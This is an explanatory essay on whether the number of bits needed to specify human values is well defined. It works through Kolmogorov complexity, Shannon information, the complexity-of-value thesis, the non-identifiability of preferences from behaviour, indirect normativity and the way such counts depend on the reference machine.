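# Are the bits needed to specify human values a well-defined quantity?

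## The claim that human values take many bits to specify

Complexity of value is a thesis from the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Its proponents think that what humans care about does not reduce to a few simple rules, so any adequate description of it has to be long. They usually measure that length in bits. The thesis serves as a premise in arguments about AI risk. According to these arguments, training conveys too few of the many bits needed to specify human values, so a trained system may well end up with goals its makers did not intend.

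This kind of argument relies on "the bits needed to specify human values" having a definite value, even though nobody has measured it. Whether the phrase refers to a definite number depends on what the bits measure, and information theorists count bits in two ways.

### Two ways of counting bits

A bit is one choice between two alternatives, such as yes or no. Twenty bits are enough to single out one item from a list of a million, because each bit halves the list and 2^20 is 1,048,576.

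One way to count the bits needed to specify an object is to measure the length of a computer program that produces it. A program is a string of bits, and comparing the lengths of programs requires writing them for the same programming language or universal computer, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) recount in *Algorithmic Information Theory*.

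The program "print 0 a million times" outputs a string of a million zeros. It needs only about 20 bits to state the number, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction. For the record of a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it. This is because fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, so fewer than one in a million of all the possible records have a program more than 20 bits shorter than themselves. K(x) is therefore tiny for the zeros and close to a million for the tosses, even though the two strings have the same length.

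The count changes if the machine also receives another object y as input. The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y, not counting the bits in y. If y is a copy of the coin record, the program only has to print its input, so it needs a few bits instead of a million.

Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 supplies the other way of counting, and it does not measure objects one at a time. It applies to a source that emits messages with known probabilities, and its central quantity is entropy:

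$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

Entropy is within one bit of the average number of bits per message that the best possible code needs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Grünwald and Vitányi use a source with only two possible messages to show how much entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ. Suppose a sender tosses a fair coin to decide whether to transmit the million zeros or the million recorded tosses, and the receiver knows both strings in advance. The entropy of this source is 1 bit, because one yes-or-no answer identifies the message, although the second message has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits.

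Mutual information extends Shannon's measure to what one thing reveals about another. It is the average fall in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result, the report carries 1 bit about the toss when the friend is always right, about 0.53 bits when the friend is right nine times in ten, and none when the friend answers at random.

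### The complexity-of-value thesis

The earliest statements of the claim use Kolmogorov complexity. *Complexity of value*, on the wiki of the LessWrong forum, where much of this debate took place, states that human values "have high Kolmogorov complexity". *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extends the claim to idealized preferences, the ones people would hold after reflecting on their own thinking as far as possible. Both conclude that an AI with a randomly chosen goal is very unlikely to pursue anything people would find worthwhile, much as a random string of digits is unlikely to be a particular person's phone number.

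The fullest statement of this claim is an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, *Complexity of value*, last updated in 2016. The entry starts with an AI that programmers must finish completely before switching it on, and that cannot learn anything more from humans afterwards. For such an AI to do the right things, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. The thesis therefore covers only goals that programmers write down directly, and leaves out what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions. When a reader of Arbital's copy of the entry asked what those were, the reply gave examples such as an AI that detects ambiguities in its labelled data and asks about them, or one that models human minds to work out what people want.

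To build intuition, Yudkowsky borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and good reputation. The items do not seem to reduce to one another. A weak optimizer for happiness might give people a little more freedom because that makes them a little happier, but a powerful one could produce more happiness by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. Yudkowsky conjectures that the items really are irreducible and that the list is "not encodable in one page of Python code". He grants that nobody can establish this definitively without first settling what makes a value claim correct.

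He contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, and the core they acquired in the process later let them discover general relativity. If values have no such core, good conduct on three kinds of moral problem is little evidence of good conduct on a fourth.

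Three narrower propositions would together imply the thesis, on Yudkowsky's account.

Intrinsic complexity is the claim that the things people want involve many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. In one thought experiment, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after more correction, a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer then has to explain that relationships should be real, and the AI still needs to know what makes a relationship good. Each explanation adds information that the earlier ones did not supply.

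Incompressibility is the proposition that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure did. Yudkowsky reasons by analogy with strings. No method can compress most 1,000-byte strings by much, and he notes that fewer than one in 1,024 compress even to 990 bytes. So, before examining any proposed simple principle, one should expect it to fail.

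The last of them, fragility, is the claim that the value an AI creates falls off rapidly as errors enter its specification. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, one with 950 correct bytes might yield no value at all. MIRI made the same point with a phone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Yudkowsky uses the figure of 1,000 bytes as an illustration, not an estimate.

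He also gives the thesis a formal truth condition. It is true if no method of building AI that is feasible and acceptable in the real world offers a reliably knowable way to write the AI's "object-level preferences" (its goals as such, as opposed to a procedure for finding goals) as a structure of low algorithmic complexity (a small K) and have the running AI achieve "enough of the possible value". The condition includes thresholds for what counts as low and what counts as enough, and it admits any "reasonable" definition of value. Yudkowsky restricted the methods in this kind of way to exclude, for example, a very short program that finds human values by re-running the whole of evolution.

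### From a long description to a shortage of information

On its own, the thesis applies to people who would write a goal by hand. Developers of current systems mostly train them instead, so the thesis is relevant to current practice only through a comparison of what a specification requires with what training provides. In *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, John Wentworth describes the central challenge as getting "enough bits-of-information about human values" to narrow a search space down to solutions compatible with those values.

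1. Specifying human values takes at least N bits.
2. Training supplies at most S bits about human values.
3. S is smaller than N.
4. So training leaves the goal underdetermined: many different goals fit everything that training supplied, and most of them are not the intended one.

Support for a large N comes from the complexity thesis, with N as a Kolmogorov complexity. A more recent version uses mutual information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer whose true preferences over outcomes are r\*, and an AI agent that pursues a proxy r̂, an approximate stand-in for them. If the designer conveys the preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must contain at least I(r\*; r̂) bits. They then ask how large I(r\*; r̂) must be if a highly capable agent, optimizing r̂ with full knowledge of its environment, is to stay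 above a safety threshold V†. Their answer is a lower bound:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The baseline b is the average true reward, plus half a standard deviation, when the agent optimizes the best goal anyone could choose without information about the designer's preferences. The second factor, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V† differs from one that lands heads with probability b. If, for example, the threshold V† is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, b is 0.001, and p is one in a million, the divergence is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits.

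For a real coding agent, Marklund and colleagues expect far more bits to be needed. A single outcome there is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any given one will probably be unattainable. Their proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, and that the preferences are independent of what the environment allows. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group share one reward.

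The case for a small S starts from how little information a single training signal can carry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's responses and developers train it toward the preferred ones. One comparison between two responses has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so 100,000 comparisons carry at most 100,000 bits about anything, including human values. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a similar intuition about reinforcement learning on tasks. When a language model trains on text, every token (a word or fragment of a word) provides a signal. Reinforcement learning often provides one number, success or failure, at the end of an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Bits per sample* expresses this difference as a formula: the bits gained per unit of computation equal the samples per unit of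 computation times the bits per sample. Both factors are low for reinforcement learning. Both pieces concern learning in general, but they bear on values because a signal cannot carry more bits about values than it carries in total.

The people who give the feedback may be a further limit. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback as a two-stage channel in which people first compress their values into a judgment about the case at hand and then express that judgment as an observable signal. Information lost at either stage never reaches the training data.

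The claim that S is less than N is usually a judgment, because the people who make the argument seldom put figures on both. Yudkowsky states it most concretely in his worry about labelled data. The data may lack the distinctions needed to determine all 1,000 bytes, and "it's very bad if 50 bytes are left ambiguous". If the data don't constrain those 50 bytes, or 400 bits, then 2^400 different specifications fit the data equally well.

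Underdetermination is alarming only if value is also fragile, because a wide choice of goals would do little harm if most of them were nearly as good as the intended one. The assumption of fragility is still in use. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of a core argument that AI is dangerous, and characterizes human feedback as a partial encoding of human values.

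### What N and S each depend on

Anyone who wants to put a figure on N, read as the length of a description, has to settle five things:

- The target, meaning the object that the description should pick out. It might be the preferences people have now, the ones they would reach on reflection, or whatever in human biology and experience generates those preferences.
- The reference machine, since the length of a program depends on the language it is in.
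- The computing time that the program may use before it delivers its answer.
- The tolerance, or how far a specified goal may depart from the target and still count as a match. The goals within the tolerance form the acceptable set, and a description may be free to pick out any of them.
- What the receiver already has. A description for a blank machine and one for a machine that holds a library of human writing are descriptions for different readers.

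S is Shannon information, the average reduction in uncertainty that a training signal brings. Its value depends on a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible goals before the signal arrives. For example, the label "this response is better" carries one bit for a learner that gave both answers equal odds and no information for a learner that was already certain of it. K(x), by contrast, depends only on x once the reference machine is fixed.

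## What exactly would be described

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a definite object, usually a string. A record of a million coin tosses has one because everyone can agree on which string the record is. "Human values" is not a string, so anyone who wants the length of its shortest program must first choose a string to represent it. Sotala points out in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that no satisfactory definition of human values exists. People who argue about how many bits are needed to specify human values have had quite different objects in mind.

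### Four things to write down

The object described might be a function that scores possible worlds, a policy that assigns an action to every situation, a list of principles, or a procedure that consults or models humans. Each would represent friendship, an item on Frankena's list, differently.

Arguments about AI risk usually concern the scoring function. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for instance, treats an advanced AI's goals as a utility function that assigns a value to each state of affairs. To include friendship, such a function has to identify the people in a raw description of a world, perhaps a list of events or particle positions, and tell a friend from a salesman who remembers birthdays. It also has to specify how to weigh friendship against safety and knowledge, because some worlds have more of one and less of another. It doesn't have to specify how to make or keep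 a friend.

The policy of one person, Maria, includes what she does when a friend asks for help moving house on a Sunday, when she hears a secret, and when she loses an argument. A faithful record of it also includes the birthdays she forgets. Her poor memory, temper and false beliefs all take up bits, although she values none of them.

A list of principles looks much shorter. At eight bits per character, the word "friendship" takes 80 bits, and a hundred principles like "keep your friends' secrets" would take about 24,000 bits, or 3,000 characters. The list is this short because the reader already knows what friends and secrets are. A machine that doesn't know could decode the 80 bits into the word but couldn't use them to recognise a friendship. On Arbital, Yudkowsky doubts that the terms on Frankena's list have simple definitions that separate their valuable forms from the worthless ones.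 If the description has to include those definitions too, it grows toward the length of the scoring function. Principles also don't settle conflicts between them, such as what Maria should do when a friend asks her to lie for him.

A procedure for following Maria's values about friendship need not contain any facts about friendship. It could be "If a decision affects Maria's friendships, ask her and do what she wants", or a program that models her brain and puts the question to the model. The bits specify how to find or model Maria and interpret her answers, and the same code would also work for her views on music.

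A scoring function, a planning algorithm and a model of the environment together determine a policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most as long as programs for those three plus a little code to combine them. This gives Maria's actual policy only if the planning algorithm reproduces all her mistakes.

### Behaviour does not determine values

Engineers who want a machine to learn what people want often work backwards from a policy to a reward function, which gives every action in every state a number. Reward functions are usually much shorter than policies, and they still apply when circumstances change. But people are not fully rational, and nobody knows exactly how irrational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that under these conditions behaviour does not determine the reward function.

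"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" represents a person by two parts. The reward function R expresses what the person wants, as numbers between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

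Every reward function then fits every person's behavior, because some planner ignores the reward function and always returns the person's policy π. An agent that maximizes its guess at R cannot rule out losing at least half as much as it would in the worst possible case.

The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is Occam's razor: prefer the pair with the shortest description. It fails here, because three absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits:

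- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account Maria wants nothing.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action π picks and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Maria is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, forgotten birthdays included.
- The reward is −1 for whatever action π picks and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Maria hates everything she does and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

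The proof is short. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation, so a program for any pair that fits is nearly a program for π, and no such pair can be much shorter than π itself. A few lines of code also build each absurd pair from π. For some small constant c, then,

$$K(p,R)\ \ge\ K(\pi)-c \quad\text{for every pair that fits,}\qquad K(\text{absurd pair})\ \le\ K(\pi)+c.$$

For any pair (p, R) that fits, including the correct one, another pair with the opposite values also fits. It flips the sign of R, and its planner flips the sign back before planning as p does. Describing this second pair takes only two extra sign changes, so Kolmogorov complexity can't be used to distinguish a Maria who loves her friends from one who wishes them harm and always fails to bring it about.

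These results hold for any language in which the basic operations have short programs. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have the code "00". Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that Occam's razor would still fail if it penalized running time as well as length.

An argument that the reasonable pairs are shorter still would rescue it, but Armstrong and Mindermann think those pairs are longer. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with people's judgments about when someone is acting irrationally. They only conjecture that these pairs are longer, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would come close to solving the whole problem.

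They argue partly from how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get the size of such errors right. They also argue that the judgments themselves vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles where many people depart from standard decision theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular decomposition therefore contains information about the person who made it as well as about Maria.

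The evidence from bias is weaker than it looks. Maria's policy already records how much she would pay for chocolate in every situation. It lacks the verdict that the digits should not have mattered, but one general rule about irrelevant numbers might supply thousands of such verdicts. Variation between judges could also shorten the description, because if any reasonable judge's pair would do, the description can use the shortest one.

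The extra length, whatever its size, is the conditional complexity K(p, R given π), which is the number of bits someone would still need to specify p and R after learning everything Maria would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann say that "normative assumptions" have to supply these bits. People probably share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives. Without such assumptions, the length of Maria's reward function could be almost anything from a few bits, if the reward is zero everywhere, to about the length of her whole policy.

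One way to narrow the range is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, but she calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

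If Alice were a program, a reader could tell from her code whether she was calculating card odds or reading Bob's behaviour, but only if they knew that the variable called "probability of winning" really represented that probability. For a human Alice, someone would have to find what corresponds to that variable in her brain. Sotala proposes a target of this kind, defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, a term from reinforcement learning for a learned estimate of future reward.

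### A short rule can have long results

If the target is in someone's head, it could be the mechanism that formed the values or the values that it formed. Suppose that Maria was born with a fairly short rule, on which warm company feels good and isolation hurts. Twenty years later she would drive through the night for two particular people, and she thinks that gossip about them is shabby but teasing is fine. Nobody could derive this from the rule alone. If v stands for her adult values, r for the inborn rule, L for her brain's learning algorithm and e for everything she has experienced, then

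$$K(v)\ \le\ K(r)+K(L)+K(e)+c.$$

Her values can take far more bits to describe than the rule and the learning algorithm together, but only because her experience supplies the extra bits. Some writers on alignment think people have a modest innate reward function and mostly learned social values. If they are right, "human values take few bits" may be true of r and false of v. An AI that received only r and then had a different upbringing might end up with values Maria would not recognise.

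Without outside input, a process cannot produce anything with a Kolmogorov complexity much higher than its own. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The R-pentomino, a starting pattern of just five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into scattered small shapes. A list of their positions is much longer than the starting pattern, but the final grid still has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a tiny program can produce it from the rules, the five cells and the number of steps.

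Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, has warned against equating the complexity of values with the complexity of outcomes. Complex values might lead to a simple future, and simple values can lead to a complex one. For example, the goal of winning at Go fits in a sentence, but the games that result vary widely. So a good future full of art, friendship and adventure is not by itself evidence that the goal behind it takes many bits to write down.

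People also disagree about how much of human complexity is value. Some people with Tourette syndrome curse at random, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others. A complete description of their brains would include these facts, but few would want an AI to preserve them for their own sake. Sceptics therefore ask for a separate argument that much of the complexity in people's brains is relevant to their values, and that they would still care about it on reflection. Defenders of the complexity thesis answer that the sceptics bear the burden of proof, because human decisions come from complicated brains and simplicity is too rare to expect without strong evidence. The sceptics reply that simplicity is common in some classes of things, such as mathematics, and that someone has to show that minds don't belong to such a class.

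The defenders' answer would be convincing if values were like random strings, as in Yudkowsky's comparison, but nobody has shown that what people would endorse on reflection is like that. The defenders' better evidence is the record of failed attempts to simplify human values. Arbital adds Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of sensory information.

### Whose values, and after how much reflection

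The number of bits needed to specify one person's values depends on what is already given. Suppose a file contains the values of every living person. Picking out Maria's entry takes only about 33 bits, because 2^33 is a little over eight billion. If we have only a description of an average person's values, we need enough bits to list how Maria's differ, such as who her friends are and perhaps an unusual readiness to put loyalty before honesty. If we have nothing, we need K(Maria's values) bits, which includes everything she shares with everybody else. These three quantities could differ by many orders of magnitude.

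Describing a whole group can take fewer bits than describing one of its members. "All strings of a million bits" is a short description, although almost every string in that set takes about a million bits to describe. Similarly, a description of the range of human values might be shorter than a description of one person's values.

Many people in this debate want to specify the values that people would agree on after a great deal of thought, rather than Maria's values or a list of everyone's. Yudkowsky's proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected for longer. Critics see no particular reason why the result should be coherent. Small differences in what someone reads or thinks about early on might lead to very different conclusions centuries later, and two people might reflect forever without agreeing. If so,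 "what humanity would want on reflection" could mean many different things, and a description that picks out one of them has to be longer, because it must also specify the order of the arguments, how long the reflection lasts and how to settle the disagreements that remain.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* discusses how to turn a person's partial and conflicting preferences into one complete reward function, and recommends aiming for an adequate result instead of an elegant one. An adequate result does not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and her strong values have a strong influence on it unless her other values strongly oppose them. Many reward functions could pass this test for the same person. Whoever does the resolving then chooses among them, and so supplies the bits that record the choice.

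### Descriptions that point to people

If nobody can write the values down, a programmer might specify them indirectly. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The best-known attempt to make this precise is Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Christiano did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

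*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, summarizes a proposal to model one human brain mathematically and specify an environment in which that brain can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function U is whatever the brain comes up with. This defines U in the way that "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines a number, since the definition is easy to state even though nobody could carry out the calculation. The hope is that an AI could reason about U without running the whole simulation.

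The definition doesn't mention friendship, but it isn't necessarily short. One of Christiano's ideas for the brain model was to record a person's inputs and outputs and take the simplest model consistent with them. A one-gigabyte recording is eight billion bits. A programmer can collect these bits without understanding them, unlike the bits of a scoring function.

These specifications may not pick out the right object. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, noted that if the universe is deterministic and has a succinct description, the best specification of a human's behaviour will consist essentially of that description. A search for the simplest model of Maria would then return the laws of physics and an initial state, and reveal nothing about Maria in particular.

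The blog post raises a different objection, that some modelling choices are also choices about values. A hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly, so perhaps the model should leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer hunger may be part of what makes people care about one another. Someone also has to choose the person and decide how many years the reflection lasts. These choices add little to the length of the definition, since a yes-or-no decision such as whether to include hunger adds one bit, and a thousand such decisions add a thousand bits. However, each combination of answers may define a different U, and nothing in the definition shows which U people want.

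Changing a single word can have the same effect. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suspects that his preferences over possible worlds have no simple specification, and is sure that he doesn't know one. So he defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it after an idealized process of reflection. He then replaces "world" with "action" and gets a different function from a sentence of nearly the same length. He thinks the version about actions may be easier to define, because whole worlds are so large and strange that judging them might require people to become very different, while "actions are close to home".

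Proposals like these are the "meta" solutions that the complexity-of-value thesis leaves out. Yudkowsky had to exclude them explicitly because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish between direct and indirect descriptions. A program that simulates Maria for centuries and then prints a scoring function is a program for that function, so the function's complexity can be no greater than the program's length. An indirect description that worked would therefore put an upper limit on the complexity of the values themselves. Yudkowsky's imaginary program that re-runs evolution is a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, with 100 states. With two symbols, such a machine takes only about 1,700 bits to write down, so any values it found would take at most about that many, give or take a constant.

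If meta solutions count, the relevant number is the length of a reliable pointer to human values, which is also unknown. Arbital describes the rules for such pointers as unsolved, because nobody currently knows a simple function that takes observations of humans and returns their true values.

One reader of the entry doubted that the exact length mattered. The reader thought that what people want is obviously not so simple and so confidently known that they could commit to a specification now, and that it was unclear what practical difference finer distinctions would make. The reply was that finer distinctions matter even for modest tasks. Someone who only wants an AI to paint all cars pink still has to avoid getting galaxies full of pink cars, and an AI that should pause when someone presses a button needs a description of pausing. Such descriptions also have lengths, and they could be much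 shorter than a description of everything people value.

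## How the count depends on the language of description

The length of a description, whether of pausing, pink cars or everything Maria values, depends on the language it is written in. The shortest Python program for a scoring function almost certainly differs in length from the shortest Lisp program for it. Information theorists usually respond with the invariance theorem, which limits how much K can change with the choice of reference machine.

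### The invariance theorem

Let A and B be two reference machines, and let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x on each. An interpreter for A, written for B, is a string of bits i with the following effect. When B receives i followed by any program for A, it outputs whatever A would output for that program. Now take the shortest program for x on A. Putting i in front of it gives a program for x on B, and the shortest program on B can't be longer than this one. So

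$$K_B(x)\ \le\ K_A(x)+|i|,$$

where |i| is the length of the interpreter. An interpreter j that runs B's programs on A gives the same inequality in the other direction, and the two together give

$$|K_A(x)-K_B(x)|\ \le\ \max(|i|,|j|)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The same interpreter works for a nursery rhyme and an encyclopedia, so one number limits the difference between the two languages' counts for all objects. The smallest such number is the invariance constant. Solomonoff published a version of this result a year before Kolmogorov and called the interpreter the "translation instructions" (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*).

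B also needs some way to find where the interpreter ends and the program begins. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) gives every machine a code e and starts each program with as many 1s as e has bits, then a 0, then e. This prefix takes 2|e| + 1 bits, or 2,001 bits if e has 1,000. Another code in the same paper writes the length of e in binary and needs only about 1,020 bits. The choice of how to mark this boundary can therefore change the constant by almost a thousand bits.

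Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates the theorem with Lisp and Python, and remarks that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings. This works well for the questions mathematicians usually ask, which concern infinite families of strings. For example, the length of the shortest program that prints n zeros grows no faster than the logarithm of n on every universal machine, whatever the constant.

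Human values are a single object that doesn't grow, so the invariance theorem guarantees only that their shortest descriptions in two universal languages differ in length by at most some constant, which is true of any two lengths. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, note that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and matters most for short strings.

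### A machine on which human values take one bit

Let v be a complete specification of human values, in whatever form someone has settled on, and let U be an ordinary reference machine. Two rules define a new machine M:

- On the input 0, M outputs v.
- On any input that starts with 1, M drops the 1 and runs the rest as U would.

Let U be a universal machine and v a string that encodes human values. Let M be a machine that outputs v when given the single bit 0, and runs U on the rest of the input when the first bit is 1. M can compute everything that U can. On M, v takes one bit, and every other object takes exactly one bit more than on U. The invariance theorem still holds, but its constant is about as large as the bit count in dispute. If v takes a million bits on U, then any interpreter for M written for U must be at least 999,999 bits long, because adding the bit 0 to the end of it gives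 a program for v on U.

The same trick can make the description longer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2008) describes a universal machine that produces strings of zeros so seldom that they count as more complex than any other string of the same length. A designer could similarly build a machine that outputs v only for programs that begin with a trillion extra 1s and handles all other objects almost as U does. So for every whole number from 1 upwards, there is a universal machine on which the shortest description of human values is exactly that many bits long.

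Delahaye and Zenil point out that if one string is simpler than another on some machine, it is possible to construct a universal machine on which the second is simpler. Suppose that the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a simple goal in AI safety, takes 500 bits on U and human values take a million. On M, the paperclip goal takes 501 bits and human values take one. A machine with a longer table of built-in outputs could put any dozen goals in any order its designer chose, provided that each takes at least a dozen bits on U.

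Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that every string has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. They call this "more of a philosophical nuisance", because it happens only on machines designed for the purpose. Whoever builds M must already have v. In their example, a programmer hides a long text in a new language as a built-in variable j. The program "print j" is short, but the full text reappears when the program is compiled into the processor's own instructions.

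The objection is right that using M doesn't save anyone the work of finding out what human values are. But showing that M hides a million bits requires describing M on another machine. If M is the reference machine instead, U lacks something obvious.

Fewer people would call a machine absurd if it only had short codes for ordinary concepts. Bauwens and colleagues describe how to add a hundred or so chosen operations to a universal machine so that each takes ten bits to call and no other description gets more than ten bits longer. They want these operations for mathematical proofs, but ten bits allow 1,024 codes, so a designer could instead add a thousand definitions, such as friend, promise, secret and apology. A hundred principles of four words each would then take about 4,000 bits, and the machine would already contain what the words mean. None of these definitions is a specification of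 human values. Whether the machine is biased depends on whether its vocabulary counts as general equipment, like the libraries that Python programmers use without counting their length, or as part of the specification.

### War and Peace

In his 1965 paper, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one machine without being arbitrary. But he supposed that the estimates from different "reasonable" machines would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands" (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's translation). If so, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a definite number.

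The novel has about three million characters. Even if the shortest possible program for it needed only one bit per character, a difference of a few hundred bits would be about one part in ten thousand of the program's length.

Kolmogorov did not explain how to choose machines that agree this closely, as his student Leonid Levin pointed out in 1977. Bauwens and colleagues think the constants are larger. They compare the constants to the size of an interpreter for a language such as Pascal, which could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, and estimate 10,000 to 100,000 bits. They call the analogy rough, but it suggests constants in the tens of thousands of bits, which Kolmogorov had hoped to rule out.

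The table shows the range in which the length of human values on one reasonable machine could fall, given the length on another. It covers a constant of 300 bits, in line with Kolmogorov's guess, and a constant of 30,000 bits, within the range that Bauwens and colleagues suggest.

| Length on the first machine | Constant of 300 bits | Constant of 30,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | 1 to 600 | 1 to 30,300 |
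| 10,000 bits | 9,700 to 10,300 | 1 to 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 999,700 to 1,000,300 | 970,000 to 1,030,000 |

A claim that human values take 300 bits is meaningless on either estimate unless the machine is specified, because the choice of machine could account for the whole figure. A figure of a million bits is about as well defined as the complexity of *War and Peace*, even with the larger constant. A figure of 10,000 bits is fairly precise if Kolmogorov was right, but almost uninformative if Bauwens and colleagues are.

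Some of the best-known illustrations are close to this middle case. Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes are 8,000 bits, and his page of Python code, at 2,000 characters or so, would be about 16,000 bits. The one-gigabyte recording of a person's inputs and outputs is so long that neither constant matters.

The table gives upper bounds, and the actual differences may be smaller. A programmer moving a sorting program from Python to Lisp rewrites it rather than attaching a Python interpreter. The shortest programs for v on two ordinary machines might therefore differ in length by much less than the constant, but this can't be checked because nobody has either program.

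### The gap between two goals

Some arguments about AI risk require only that human values take many more bits to specify than simple goals such as making paperclips, whatever the exact lengths are. One might hope that the choice of machine cancels out in this comparison, since it affects both lengths.

It needn't cancel. Let w be the paperclip goal. At worst, moving from A to B lengthens the description of one goal by |i| and shortens the description of the other by |j|, so

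$$\Big|\big[K_A(v)-K_A(w)\big]-\big[K_B(v)-K_B(w)\big]\Big|\ \le\ |i|+|j|.$$

The gap is therefore fixed only up to the sum of the two translation constants, which can be twice the uncertainty about either length. If human values take 5,000 more bits to describe than the paperclip goal on A, and both interpreters are 300 bits long, the gap on B is between 4,400 and 5,600 bits. If both interpreters are 30,000 bits long, the paperclip goal might have the longer description on B. If the gap on A were a million bits, human values would have the longer description on B in both cases.

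The gap may be steadier than this, because both goals need a description of the physical world in which paperclips and people can be found. A change of language that affects only this shared part changes both lengths by the same amount. But a machine with a thousand built-in definitions of concepts such as friendship and promises would change the gap, because it would shorten v and leave w almost unchanged.

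The exact size of the gap matters when complexity appears in an exponent, as in MIRI's conclusion about randomly chosen goals. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the probability that an AI ends up with a goal. Shifting the gap by 600 bits then changes the odds between the two goals by a factor of 2^600, a number with 181 digits. If the gap was a million bits, human values remain extremely improbable. If it was 500 bits, the shift could make human values the more probable goal.

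Levin argued in 1977 that an additive constant in complexity can be no more than tens of bits to be acceptable in practice, because complexity appears in the exponents of important expressions. Bauwens and colleagues consider using complexity to set a standard for statistical proof in court, where the strength of the evidence would depend on such an exponent, but they see no practical hope of reaching the required precision.

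### Attempts to find a natural machine

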